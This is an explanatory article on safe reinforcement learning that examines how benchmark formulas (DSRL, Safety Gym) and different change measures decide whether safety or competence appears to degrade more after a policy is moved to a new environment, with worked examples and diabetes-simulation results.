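# Comparing reward loss and cost violation on a common scale when a safe reinforcement learning policy is moved to a new environment

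## What does it mean to say that safety degrades more than competence?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it learns, which maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records unsafe events such as a collision or a speed above some limit. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a set level. Researchers usually train these policies in a simulator and then run them elsewhere, for example on a real robot whose joints have more friction than the simulated ones. There, reward usually falls and cost usually rises.

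The claim that safety degrades more than competence in a new environment takes several forms. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) recommend one of their training methods for domains where they expect a changed environment to have a "significantly larger effect on constraint satisfaction than on the return". In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) describe a "safety generalization gap" in simulated diabetes care. It is hard to define "more" here because reward and cost have no common unit.

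### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, for which most papers cite a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), incurs a cost c(s, a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. Write R for the total reward in an episode (the return), C for the total cost, and d for the cost threshold. The problem is then

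maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over many episodes. Since the constraint applies to the average, a policy can satisfy it and still exceed d in some episodes. Papers also write the threshold as κ or β, or call it the budget.

Many definitions include a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which gives less weight to later rewards and costs. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses undiscounted episode totals. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) defines its problem with discounting but reports undiscounted totals as estimates of the discounted ones. The arithmetic below uses undiscounted totals.

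In this model, reward measures how well the agent does the task and cost measures safety, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. "Competence" therefore means return, and "safety" means cost. CRAX, a set of simulated robot tasks, includes typical costs. In one task, the robot incurs a fixed cost at every step on which it exceeds a speed limit. In another, it must walk under a low ceiling, and the cost grows with its height above the limit. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe when its cost per episode stays below 25.

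### Two changes without a shared unit

To measure degradation, researchers train a policy in one environment (the nominal environment), freeze it, and run it in a different one (the shifted environment). If its return and cost are R0 and C0 in the nominal environment and R1 and C1 in the shifted one, the policy has lost R0 − R1 in return and gained C1 − C0 in cost.

Mankowitz and colleagues trained an agent to solve each of ten simulated control tasks within its cost threshold, then altered the physics by growing amounts. Return fell, and the amount by which cost exceeded the threshold rose. This is good evidence that both get worse, but it doesn't show which degrades more. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, corrupted the agent's sensor readings instead of altering the physics, and defined the changes in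 cost and reward as separate quantities.

Taken literally, the claim that safety degrades more would be

C1 − C0 > R0 − R1.

The left side is in units of cost, perhaps unsafe steps, and the right side is in points of reward. The inequality has no truth value until someone divides each side by a scale:

(C1 − C0) / s_C > (R0 − R1) / s_R.

Here s_C is a reference amount of cost and s_R is a reference amount of return. The dispute is about how to choose them.

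The claim that safety degrades more than competence is often made alongside the claim that cost should count for more than reward. Liu and colleagues argue for the second claim because a violation in the real world could be fatal. They may well be right about how bad a given rise in cost is, but that doesn't show whether cost rose by a large amount. Also, a designer who sets d above zero has already accepted some cost, so at least in that designer's model an unsafe step is not a catastrophe.

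### A running example

In a hypothetical example, an episode has 1,000 steps and a maximum return of 1,000, as in the tasks of Mankowitz and colleagues. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. After the move to a new environment, return falls from 800 to 600 and cost rises from 20 to 30.

Relative to their starting values, return fell by 25% (200/800) and cost rose by 50% (10/20). By this measure, safety degraded twice as much as competence.

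If we instead count safe steps, safety fell by one percentage point, from 98% of steps (980) to 97% (970). Return fell by twenty points, from 80% of the maximum to 60%. By this measure, competence degraded twenty times as much as safety. Both this description and the previous one are correct for the same episodes.

With these numbers, the general inequality becomes 10/s_C > 200/s_R, which holds exactly when s_R/s_C is greater than 20. The first reading divides by the starting values, 800 for reward and 20 for cost, so the ratio is 40 and safety degrades more. The second divides by the largest possible values, 1,000 for each, so the ratio is 1 and competence degrades more. Any method of scaling amounts to choosing this ratio, even if the person doing the scaling doesn't think of it that way.

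### The arbitrary zero of reward

The first reading uses percentage changes, which need no outside reference values but are meaningful only if zero means "none". The zero of reward is a convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale, on which a fall from 20 °C to 10 °C is not a halving of heat.

Suppose the designer adds a constant b to the reward at every step of an episode with a fixed length of T steps. Every policy's return rises by bT, so the best policy is still the best. The constraint involves only cost, so the same policies remain allowed. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the optimal policy. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) covers the discounted case, where adding (1 − γ)k to every reward raises the expected future reward from every state by k and leaves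 the agent's preferences between actions unchanged.

In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from state s to state s′, for any function Φ, without changing which policies are optimal. Adding a constant is the case where Φ has the same value everywhere. In the restatement of the theorem given by *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), these are also the only transition-based additions that preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the task, apart from positive rescaling and constant shifts.

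In the running example, adding a constant b to each step's reward changes the percentage fall in return to 200/(800 + 1,000b). The numerator stays at 200 while the denominator can take nearly any value, depending on b.

| Added to each step's reward | Return before | Return after | Fall in return | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1,800 | 1,600 | 11% | 50% |
| 0 | 800 | 600 | 25% | 50% |
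| −0.4 | 400 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 300 | 100 | 67% | 50% |
| −0.7 | 100 | −100 | 200% | 50% |

The robot makes the same movements in every row of the table. When 1 is added to the reward at each step, return appears to fall only slightly. When 0.5 is subtracted, the percentage loss of return exceeds the percentage rise in cost, which reverses the conclusion. Multiplying all rewards by ten would change no percentage in the table, because the factor cancels, so percentages correct for the unit of reward but not for where its zero is set.

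Constants of this kind are common. In the low-ceiling task of Tomilin and colleagues, the reward at each step is the robot's forward speed, plus 1.0, minus a small penalty for effort. Over 1,000 steps, the constant adds 1,000 points to the return, so a fall in return looks smaller as a percentage.

Even when a task's returns range from 0 to 1,000, zero may not be the right baseline, because a policy with no skill may score higher. Suppose an untrained policy scores 500 in the running example. Training then added 300 points and the shift removed 200 of them, so the loss is 67%, the same as in the row where the designer subtracts 0.5 per step. Some benchmarks normalise return against reference policies for this reason.

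The argument requires episodes of fixed length. Several of the robots in CRAX can fall over, which ends the episode, so adding a positive constant to the reward at each step rewards the robot for staying upright. For example, a reckless policy that earned 2 per step and fell after 400 steps would have a return of 800, while a careful one that earned 0.7 per step for all 1,000 steps would have a return of 700. Adding 1 to every step would change the returns to 1,200 and 1,700, making the careful policy the better one. The formal theory has a matching condition. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) require Φ to be zero at terminal states, the states in which an episode has ended, which rules out a non-zero constant. The designer is therefore less free to move the zero of reward in tasks that can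 end early, but this does not make the zero a natural one.

Cost differs from reward because a cost of zero normally means that nothing unsafe happened. The mathematics doesn't require this. A designer could add 1 to the cost of every step and 1,000 to the threshold, and the same policies would satisfy the constraint. The running example would then have a cost of 1,020 before the move and 1,030 after, a rise of 1%. Nobody scores safety like this, because people want zero to keep its meaning. Zero has a similar meaning even when cost is not a simple count. In the low-ceiling task, it means the robot never rose above the limit. Changing the unit doesn't affect the meaning of zero either. Mankowitz and colleagues report cost as an average per step, which would turn 20 and 30 into 0.02 and 0.03, still a rise of 50%.

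A statement such as "return fell by a quarter" therefore often has no definite meaning, even when it is set beside one that does, such as "unsafe steps rose by half."

### Maximising return and capping cost

Training also treats the two quantities differently, because the objective rewards every increase in return but rewards a reduction in cost only while cost is above the threshold d. A common method, which Mankowitz and colleagues also use, is to maximise E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where λ is a weight on cost that the algorithm adjusts during training. The algorithm raises λ when cost is above d and lowers it, if necessary to zero, when cost is below d. Once λ is zero, making the policy safer does not improve the objective.

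An ideal learner would use up the whole cost allowance, d. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* for problems with finitely many states and actions. If every policy that maximises return without regard to cost breaks the constraint, then every optimal policy under the constraint has an expected cost of exactly d.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the threshold is 20 and a policy with return 700 and cost 15 is proposed as optimal. Some unconstrained policy has a higher return, say 900, with cost 115. If each episode uses the unconstrained policy with probability 5% and the proposed policy otherwise, the average cost is 0.95 × 15 + 0.05 × 115 = 20, which the constraint allows, and the average return is 0.95 × 700 + 0.05 × 900 = 710. The proposed policy was therefore not optimal. The same construction works whenever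 the proposed policy's cost is below the threshold, and in this setting a single policy can achieve the same averages without random switching. Liu and colleagues had earlier reached the same conclusion for what they call tempting problems, in which some unsafe policy has a higher return than the best safe one. They infer that an optimal policy is vulnerable because it is on the safety boundary.

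If a policy's cost is exactly at the threshold of 20, a cost of 21 in the new environment is a violation. A drop in return from 800 to 799 violates nothing, because the problem has no minimum return. Even a shift equally likely to raise or lower the cost would produce violations half of the time. A study that counts violations will therefore find many safety failures after quite small changes, with no corresponding count of competence failures. If the designer had also required a return of at least 800, the slightest loss of competence would count as a failure too.

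This applies to some trained policies much more than others. Fan and colleagues point out that standard algorithms often stop short of the boundary. The trained policies that Liu and colleagues attacked had almost no cost before the attack. One group, trained to drive a simulated car, averaged 0.16 per episode. In two CRAX tasks, even an agent that ignored cost ended up within the limit at the easiest level, so the theorem's condition fails there. The training algorithm also matters. With a threshold of 25, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPOLag used most of the allowance on two tasks, while SACLag settled at costs of 5.4 and 0.4, and a policy at 0.4 would still count as safe if its cost rose sixtyfold in a new environment.

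## How do benchmarks and studies normalise return and cost?

A researcher who needs values for s_R and s_C can take them from a benchmark, which is a shared set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Safe reinforcement learning has several, including Safety Gym (2019) and DSRL (2023). Their designers wrote the scoring formulas to rank training algorithms. In the running example, the loss of safety looks larger than the loss of competence under the DSRL formulas, but smaller under the Safety Gym formulas.

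### DSRL: the range of returns and the cost threshold

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DSRL for algorithms that learn from recorded episodes and never act in the environment during training. (Liu and Guo were also the first two authors of the 2022 study of corrupted sensor readings.) The benchmark has 38 tasks, from simple simulated robots to simulated driving, with over 75,000 recorded episodes. A good return on one task may be a poor one on another, so the benchmark places each return between two reference values:

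normalised return = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min).

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns observed for the task. A policy that matches the worst recorded episode scores 0 and one that matches the best scores 1. The published definition multiplies the result by 100, but the results tables give fractions. For cost, the benchmark divides by the threshold:

normalised cost = C / d.

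A score of 1 means the cost C equals the threshold d. The full formula adds a small positive number to both C and d so that the fraction is still defined when the threshold is zero.

Liu and colleagues say only that they normalise cost differently from return "to better distinguish the results". The running example suggests what they mean. Costs there can range from 0 to 1,000, and the threshold is 20. Scaling cost between its lowest and highest values would give a safe policy with a cost of 19 a score of 0.019 and an unsafe policy with a cost of 21 a score of 0.021. Dividing by the threshold gives 0.95 and 1.05, where a score above 1 means the policy exceeded the threshold.

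Their ranking of algorithms fits this reading, because it puts compliance with the constraint before return. Their tables use normalised cost to separate safe agents, printed in bold, from unsafe ones, printed in grey, and mark the safe agent with the highest normalised return in blue. However, the scores are averages over three thresholds, so an algorithm can count as safe despite breaking the tightest one. For example, an algorithm whose policies always incur a cost of 30 would score 0.875 against thresholds of 20, 40 and 80, and would count as safe.

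In later work, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue more fully for treating return and cost differently. In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, they explain that costs determine which policies meet the constraint and rewards rank those that do. Their training method discards every recorded episode whose cost exceeds the threshold and relabels each remaining episode as if its cost equalled the threshold, so with a threshold of 20, an episode that cost 12 is labelled 20. Their headline result, that the method satisfies the constraint on 35 of 38 tasks, also depends only on whether each policy's cost is within the limit. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which tests single policies on DSRL under several thresholds, draws the same distinction between a return to maximise and a cost to limit.

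Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, score their method with both formulas and describe this as the standard DSRL protocol. They use lower thresholds, 10 for one group of tasks and 5 for the others. They take r_min and r_max from the dataset, whereas Liu and colleagues fix them for each task. The two versions should agree on a full dataset, but DSRL includes filters that remove some episodes, such as those with high returns. If r_max came from the remaining episodes, the same policy would score higher after such filtering.

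The range of recorded returns strongly affects a comparison of changes. Suppose that recorded returns in the running example range from 0 to 1,000. After the move, normalised return falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and normalised cost rises from 1.0 to 1.5, so the rise in cost is two and a half times the fall in return. If only fairly good policies produced the recordings, with returns between 500 and 900, normalised return falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and the two changes are equal. If the worst recorded return were 600 and the best still 900, normalised return would fall from 0.67 to 0, which is more than the rise in cost, so competence would have degraded more. The robot behaves the same way before and after the move in all three cases, which differ only in the old episodes used for normalisation.

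### Safety Gym: an agent that ignores cost

OpenAI announced *Safety Gym* in 2019 as a benchmark that includes "a standardized method of comparing algorithms". In its tasks, a simulated robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe interaction incurs a cost of 1, as in the running example. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the accompanying report by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, sets out the scoring.

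Ray and colleagues take their reference values from an agent that knows nothing about cost. They train it on each task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and record its return and cost at the end of training. Call these R_ref and C_ref. The first two scores are

normalised return = R / R_ref,

normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / (C_ref − d).

Normalised violation excludes any cost below the threshold, unlike normalised cost in DSRL. The third score is the average cost per step over all of training, divided by the same average for the reference agent.

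These scores show how much of the unconstrained agent's return a constrained algorithm keeps and how much of the excess cost it removes. Averaged over 18 tasks with a threshold of 25, PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost scored 0.24 for return and 0.026 for violation, so it removed nearly all of the excess cost but lost about three quarters of the return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which tries to enforce the constraint at every update, scored 0.784 for return and 0.593 for violation. Scores can exceed 1, which is the reference agent's score on every measure. TRPO, which also ignored cost, averaged 1.436 for return with the simplest robot and 1.513 for violation with the four-legged one.

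If the unconstrained agent in the running example earns 900 at a cost of 120, against the threshold of 20, the policy's normalised return falls from 0.89 (800/900) to 0.67 (600/900). Its normalised violation rises from 0 to 0.10 (10/100). Competence therefore degrades a little more than twice as much as safety, whereas safety degraded more in the first DSRL result.

The training score doesn't apply directly to a frozen policy, which no longer trains. The closest equivalent is the policy's cost divided by the reference agent's cost, C / C_ref. This ratio rises from 0.17 to 0.25, so competence again degrades more than safety.

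Whether to count cost below the threshold is disputed, and Ray and colleagues give reasons on both sides. In defending the training score, they argue that equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, so a measure should include all of it. Elsewhere they say that safety requirements generally have a point below which reducing cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. If a policy's cost rises from 5 to 19 in a new environment and the threshold d is 20, normalised violation stays at zero, while C / d rises from 0.25 to 0.95.

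The first argument seems stronger when the environment may change again, because a policy with a cost of 19 has almost no margin left. Su and colleagues give the example of a driving agent that gets more reward for going faster but incurs a cost above a speed of 10. They regard driving at exactly 10 as riskier than driving a little slower, even though both are within the limit. A policy that loses margin in this way becomes less robust, but normalised violation does not measure that loss.

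Normalised violation also fails when the reference agent is safe, because the denominator, C_ref − d, is then zero or negative. Ray and colleagues never let the denominator fall below one millionth. This avoids division by zero, but at that minimum a policy that exceeded the threshold by 10 would get an absurd score of ten million. In two of the CRAX tasks, the agent that ignored cost stayed within the limit at the easiest level, so the problem could arise in practice.

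### What each formula leaves unchanged

A good scale for comparing degradation should give the same result after a change that leaves the task the same, such as using a new unit for reward or, in episodes of fixed length, adding a constant to it. Changing the threshold changes the task because it alters what counts as safe, but it is still useful to know which scores depend on the threshold.

The table applies each formula to the running example, with a threshold of 20, recorded returns from 0 to 1,000, and a reference agent with a return of 900 and a cost of 120. It assumes the researcher converts the reference values and the threshold along with the rewards and costs. In the threshold column, the researcher scores one fixed policy against a new limit.

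| Formula | Multiply rewards | Add a constant to rewards | Multiply costs | Change the threshold | Bounds | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSRL return, (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) | Same | Same | Same | Same | Roughly 0 to 1 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| DSRL cost, C / d | Same | Same | Same | Changes | At least 0, no fixed upper limit | 1.00 → 1.50 |
| Safety Gym return, R / R_ref | Same | Changes | Same | Same | No fixed limits | 0.89 → 0.67 |
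| Safety Gym violation, max(0, C − d) / (C_ref − d) | Same | Same | Same | Changes | At least 0, no fixed upper limit | 0.00 → 0.10 |
| Cost relative to the reference agent, C / C_ref | Same | Same | Same | Same | At least 0, no fixed upper limit | 0.17 → 0.25 |

The DSRL return formula is unaffected by where the zero of reward is set, the arbitrary choice that caused the trouble with percentage changes. If the designer adds 1 to the reward at each of 1,000 steps, R, r_min and r_max all rise by 1,000, and the subtractions cancel the increase. Dividing by a reference return, as the Safety Gym scores do, does not cancel it. Those scores become 1,800/1,900 and 1,600/1,900, so the fall in normalised return shrinks from 0.22 to 0.11, about level with the rise of 0.10 in violation. If the designer adds 2 per step instead, the fall shrinks to 0.07, and safety appears to degrade more than reward.

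This weakness matters less in Safety Gym, where robots earn reward for moving towards a goal and for reaching it. A robot that stands still earns nothing, so zero is a sensible baseline. In CRAX's low-ceiling task, the robot receives 1.0 at every step plus its speed, so dividing by a reference return would understate the loss of skill. The formula also requires a positive R_ref, which might not hold in a benchmark whose rewards include penalties.

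Normalised violation also stays the same when a designer adds a constant to every step's cost and raises the threshold to match, because C − d and C_ref − d do not change. C / d does change, but nobody shifts costs in this way, so the dependence of C / d on the threshold matters much more.

Normalised return can fall below 0 or rise above 1 because a new policy may do worse or better than every recorded one. The full DSRL results of Liu and colleagues include average scores from −1.01 to 1.05. Normalised cost has a maximum in any task with fixed-length episodes and a limit on the cost per step, but that maximum depends on the threshold. In the running example it is 1,000/20, or 50, and lowering the threshold from 20 to 1 would raise it to 1,000.

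### Why a good ranking formula can be a poor measure of change

Ranking policies on one task requires no exchange rate between return and cost. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it. Among agents that meet it, one beats another if it is better on return or on cost during training and no worse on the other. Each step compares return with return or cost with cost, so doubling every normalised cost and moving the limit from 1 to 2 would not change the order. The order under the DSRL rule would not change either.

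A claim that safety degraded more than competence compares a change in cost with a change in return, so doubling every normalised cost would double one side of the comparison. In the notation used earlier, the DSRL formulas set s_R to r_max − r_min and s_C to d, so the ratio s_R/s_C in the first version of the running example is 1,000/20 = 50, well above the 20 at which the conclusion changes. With normalised violation, the Safety Gym formulas give a ratio of 900/100 = 9. Neither group of researchers chose these ratios to set how many points of return one unsafe step is worth, because their rankings didn't need such an exchange rate.

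The DSRL pair is especially lopsided because its two measures have different bounds. Suppose the robot in the running example fails completely in the new environment, and its return falls from 800 to 0, the lowest value on record. Its normalised return falls by 0.8 and can fall further only if the robot does worse than in every recorded episode. If its cost also rises from 20 to 37, its normalised cost rises by 0.85. By this measure, safety has degraded more than competence, even though the robot can no longer do the task at all and is unsafe on only 17 more steps out of 1,000.

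Published scores show that normalised cost can span a much wider range than normalised return. On a task in which a two-legged simulated cheetah must run without exceeding a speed limit, Keswani and colleagues report a normalised return of 1.04 and a normalised cost of 57.06 for a method called BCQ-Lag. With their threshold of 10, that is a cost of about 571 per episode. Their own method scored 0.95 for return and 0.00 for cost. For a ranking, it matters only that BCQ-Lag is over the limit, so a normalised cost of 2 would also have disqualified it. If a change of environment moved a policy from the second pair of scores to the first, its normalised cost would rise by 57, which is far larger than any plausible loss of normalised return.

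Scale affects even rankings when researchers average over several tasks. BCQ-Lag has an average normalised cost of 12.58 across nine tasks in the same group, and the cheetah task alone contributes half of the total. Without the cheetah task, the average would be 7.0, and the median over all nine is 4.72. Leaving it out changes average normalised return only from 0.52 to 0.45. An average change in cost over many tasks could likewise reflect one or two extreme failures, while an average change in return is less likely to do so.

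The Safety Gym formulas treat the two quantities more evenly, because both reference values come from the same agent, but the results still depend on that agent's cost. If the reference agent in the running example had a cost of 520 rather than 120, the same ten additional unsafe steps would raise normalised violation by 0.02 rather than 0.10. A given deterioration in safety would therefore look smaller on a more dangerous task, where the reference agent's cost is higher. A designer might accept this when comparing algorithms on the same task, but it is a poor basis for concluding that a policy has stayed safe after a move.

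Neither team presented its scores as a way to compare reward loss with cost violation. Liu and colleagues suggest that better metrics could account for environmental changes and adversarial attacks, among other things. Ray and colleagues recommend studying transfer by training an agent on the easier version of a task and moving it to the harder one, which has more hazards. Their formulas give each version its own reference agent, so an agent could score 0.8 both before and after the move despite a large fall in return, if the reference agent also earned less in the harder version.

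## Do absolute and relative changes give the same answer?

The benchmark formulas need reference values from outside the experiment, such as the best return on record. A researcher can also describe a change using only the experiment's results, as a difference, a percentage, or a multiple of the usual variation between training runs. The choice among these can change whether safety or competence appears to have degraded more. The diabetes study by Kwon and colleagues illustrates this with results for eight training algorithms before and after a move to new patients.

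### One patient for training, nine for testing

The policies in this study recommend insulin doses and meals to a simulated patient every five minutes. The simulator covers three kinds of treatment (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, and type 2 with and without one) and three age groups. For each of the nine combinations, Kwon and colleagues trained a policy on one patient and tested it on nine others from the same group. The new patients differ in traits the policy cannot observe, such as how strongly their bodies respond to insulin. Training episodes last one day and test episodes last seven. An appendix also gives seven-day results for the training patients, so the gap is probably due to the change of patient rather than the longer episodes.

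The study reports two main clinical measures. Time in range is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index is the average over time of

10 × f(G)², where f(G) = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

and G is blood glucose in mg/dL. It is zero at about 112 mg/dL and grows in both directions. Readings of 70 and 180 both score just under 8, while 54 scores about 18 and 250 about 22. Time in range therefore measures how long glucose stays within limits, and the risk index also takes account of how far it strays.

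| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, new patients (%) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.28 ± 2.22 | 76.73 ± 3.98 | 4.09 ± 0.65 | 5.72 ± 1.02 |
| CUP | 89.36 ± 3.12 | 77.70 ± 4.90 | 3.27 ± 0.79 | 5.88 ± 1.42 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08 ± 0.44 | 75.42 ± 0.38 | 3.50 ± 0.14 | 6.27 ± 0.20 |
| CRPO | 84.94 ± 4.26 | 74.50 ± 2.27 | 4.12 ± 0.76 | 6.14 ± 0.53 |
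| PPO-Lag | 85.29 ± 4.06 | 75.20 ± 2.63 | 4.07 ± 0.95 | 6.23 ± 0.58 |
| RCPO | 82.98 ± 6.12 | 74.09 ± 2.77 | 4.70 ± 1.51 | 6.40 ± 0.62 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.79 ± 4.65 | 74.43 ± 2.38 | 4.80 ± 0.88 | 6.60 ± 0.39 |
| PCPO | 36.74 ± 1.84 | 38.75 ± 0.52 | 20.34 ± 0.33 | 19.97 ± 0.33 |

The algorithms differ mainly in how they enforce the cost limit during training. Kwon and colleagues trained each one three times from different random starting points. The figures after ± are presumably standard deviations across those runs, as in their later tables.

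Seven of the eight algorithms got worse on both measures. Kwon and colleagues say in both the paper and the conference slides that time in range fell by more than 10%. This is true of all seven if it means a percentage of the starting value, but of only five if it means percentage points, since RCPO lost 8.89 points and TRPO-Lag lost 8.37.

### Five ways to express a change

In the table below, x₀ is a measure's value before the move and x₁ is its value after. The results are for Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which the Safety Gym researchers also tested. The third column restates time in range as time out of range, which rose from 12.72% to 23.27%.

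| Measure of change | Formula | Time in range | Time out of range | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | x₁ − x₀ | −10.55 points | +10.55 points | +1.62 |
| Percentage change | (x₁ − x₀) / x₀ | −12% | +83% | +40% |
| Log ratio | ln(x₁ / x₀) | −0.13 | +0.60 | +0.34 |
| Change in log-odds | ln(x₁ / (1 − x₁)) − ln(x₀ / (1 − x₀)) | −0.73 | +0.73 | needs a maximum |
| Change divided by spread | (x₁ − x₀) / standard deviation before | −4.8 | +4.8 | +2.5 |

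An absolute change is easy to interpret. Under CPO, time in range was 10.55 percentage points lower for new patients than for training patients, or about two and a half hours a day. But absolute changes don't help compare measures in different units. If time in range is written as a fraction, the loss of 10.55 becomes 0.1055, which is smaller than the rise of 1.62 in the risk index.

A percentage change has no unit, but it depends on which value the researcher divides by. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* gives a simple example in which one number is 25% larger than a second, but the second is 20% smaller than the first. In the running example, return falls by 25% and cost rises by 50% when the researcher divides by the old values. Dividing by the new values (200/600 and 10/30) gives 33% for both, so safety no longer appears to change more than competence.

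The log ratio has the same size whether a quantity rises or falls by a given factor. In the running example it is 0.29 for return and 0.41 for cost, so cost still changes more, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2. Like percentages, log ratios need a meaningful zero, which reward often lacks.

Relative changes also depend on whether a score is squared, as the risk index is. Taking its square root would give a typical deviation from ideal glucose, much as a standard deviation is the square root of a variance. With the same patient data, CPO's rise would then be 18% rather than 40%, and its log ratio would be half as large.

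The change in log-odds applies to proportions. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Under CPO, the odds of being in range fell from 6.9 to about 3.3. *Use of logit transformation within statistical analyses of experimental results* tabulates 90% as +2.20 and 10% as −2.20, so swapping success and failure changes only the sign.

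Dividing a change by the spread shows how large the change is compared with the usual random variation in training. The result doesn't depend on the unit, on where the zero is, or on whether the researcher counts successes or failures. It does depend on how consistently the algorithm trains, which is separate from how well it handles new patients.

### Counting successes or failures

CPO's risk index worsened by 40%, more than three times the 12% fall in its time in range. But in the same glucose readings, time out of range rose by 83%, about twice as much as the risk index. Whether the risk index has the larger percentage change therefore depends on whether it is compared with time in range or time out of range.

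If a policy is in range for a proportion p of the time and loses an amount Δ after the move, the percentage fall in successes is Δ/p and the percentage rise in failures is Δ/(1 − p). The rise in failures is therefore p/(1 − p) times the fall in successes. This ratio is the starting odds, 6.9 for CPO. It depends only on p and grows with it, so the choice of wording matters more for a policy that did better before the move. A policy that is in range 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1, so a loss of one percentage point is a fall of about 1% in successes and a rise of 100% in failures.

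Comparisons of safety with competence usually set a percentage fall in successes beside a percentage rise in failures, because return measures what the agent achieved and cost measures what went wrong. If both quantities start near their ideal values, this difference alone will tend to make cost look worse.

In the running example, the shortfall from the maximum return doubled, from 200 to 400, while unsafe steps rose by half, so competence degraded more than safety. Competence also degraded more when the researcher compared return with safe steps. Safety appears to degrade more only when the researcher compares return with unsafe steps, which measures competence by successes and safety by failures.

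*Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) compares changes in risk between two groups of patients. It finds that if the ratios for both outcomes (say, recovery and death) point the same way, the difference and the odds ratio will too. The running example fits this result, because return also fell by more than safe steps did in percentage points and in log-odds (0.98 against 0.42). This check needs proportions with a real zero and a real maximum, which many rewards don't have.

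The ranking of two algorithms can even depend on whether the relative change is calculated from time in range or time out of range, although both are in the same units. CPO lost 12.1% of its time in range and CRPO lost 12.3%, which makes CRPO slightly worse. But time out of range rose by 83% for CPO and 69% for CRPO, which makes CPO worse.

Medical statisticians have long known about this problem, because a trial can count either deaths or survivors. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) defines the survival ratio as the risk ratio with the labels swapped. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, describes two faults in the ordinary risk ratio: it depends on which outcome the researcher counts, and it can predict probabilities outside 0 to 1. Both faults matter here, because PCPO's patients were out of range 63% of the time before the move, and applying CPO's 83% rise to that figure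 predicts 116%. Applying CPO's 12% fall to PCPO's time in range instead predicts 32% in range, which is possible, although the actual figure was 39%.

In 1958, the Canadian physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed using the survival ratio when an intervention raises risk and the risk ratio when it lowers risk. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021), which borrows her title, supports this rule with a model of biological "switches" that turn a treatment's effect on or off. Under the model's assumptions, the ratio chosen this way stays stable across settings. Moving to a new patient raised the risk of leaving the target range, so the rule would favour counting time in range, which fell by a modest 12%. That is a reason to use time in range when predicting results for further patients, but it gives little reason to compare the 12% loss with the 40% rise in the risk index,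 because the rule doesn't cover comparisons between different kinds of measure. It is also unclear whether a switch model suits a controller that doses the same patient repeatedly.

Switching from time in range to time out of range reverses the sign of the change in log-odds but not its size. For CPO, the change is −0.73 for time in range and +0.73 for time out of range. The −0.73 is the log ratio for time in range minus the log ratio for time out of range (−0.13 − 0.60). *On the Choice of Health Inequality Measure for the Longitudinal Analysis* calls a similar property the "mirror" condition, meaning that the result keeps its size but changes sign when a researcher switches from good health to ill health. Absolute changes in a proportion also have this property.

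However, a change in log-odds calculated from averages over patients can differ from the change for each patient, a drawback that the health researcher Frank Popham calls non-collapsibility. Suppose one patient's time in range falls from 90% to 75% and another's falls from 50% to 25%. Each patient's odds fall to a third of their old value, from 9 to 3 and from 1 to 1/3. But their average time in range falls from 70% to 50%, and the odds calculated from those averages fall only to 43% of their old value. The log-odds changes in this section come from averages over many patients, so they may not match the typical change for one patient.

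Log-odds also don't give time in range and the risk index a common unit, because the risk index is not a proportion and needs a maximum before it can have odds. With a maximum of 100, which the formula reaches at glucose levels of about 20 and 600 mg/dL, CPO's change in log-odds for risk is 0.35, about half its change for time in range, which would suggest that time in range degraded more. But an average risk index near 100 would be a medical catastrophe, and even PCPO, by far the worst algorithm, scored only about 20, so calling 5.72 "5.72% of the maximum risk" understates the danger.

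### The other algorithms

The table below repeats the calculations for every algorithm. Each number measures how much a result got worse, so PCPO's negative numbers mean a slight improvement.

| Algorithm | Fall in time in range | Rise in time out of range | Rise in risk index | Time in range, log-odds | Time in range, divided by spread | Risk index, divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
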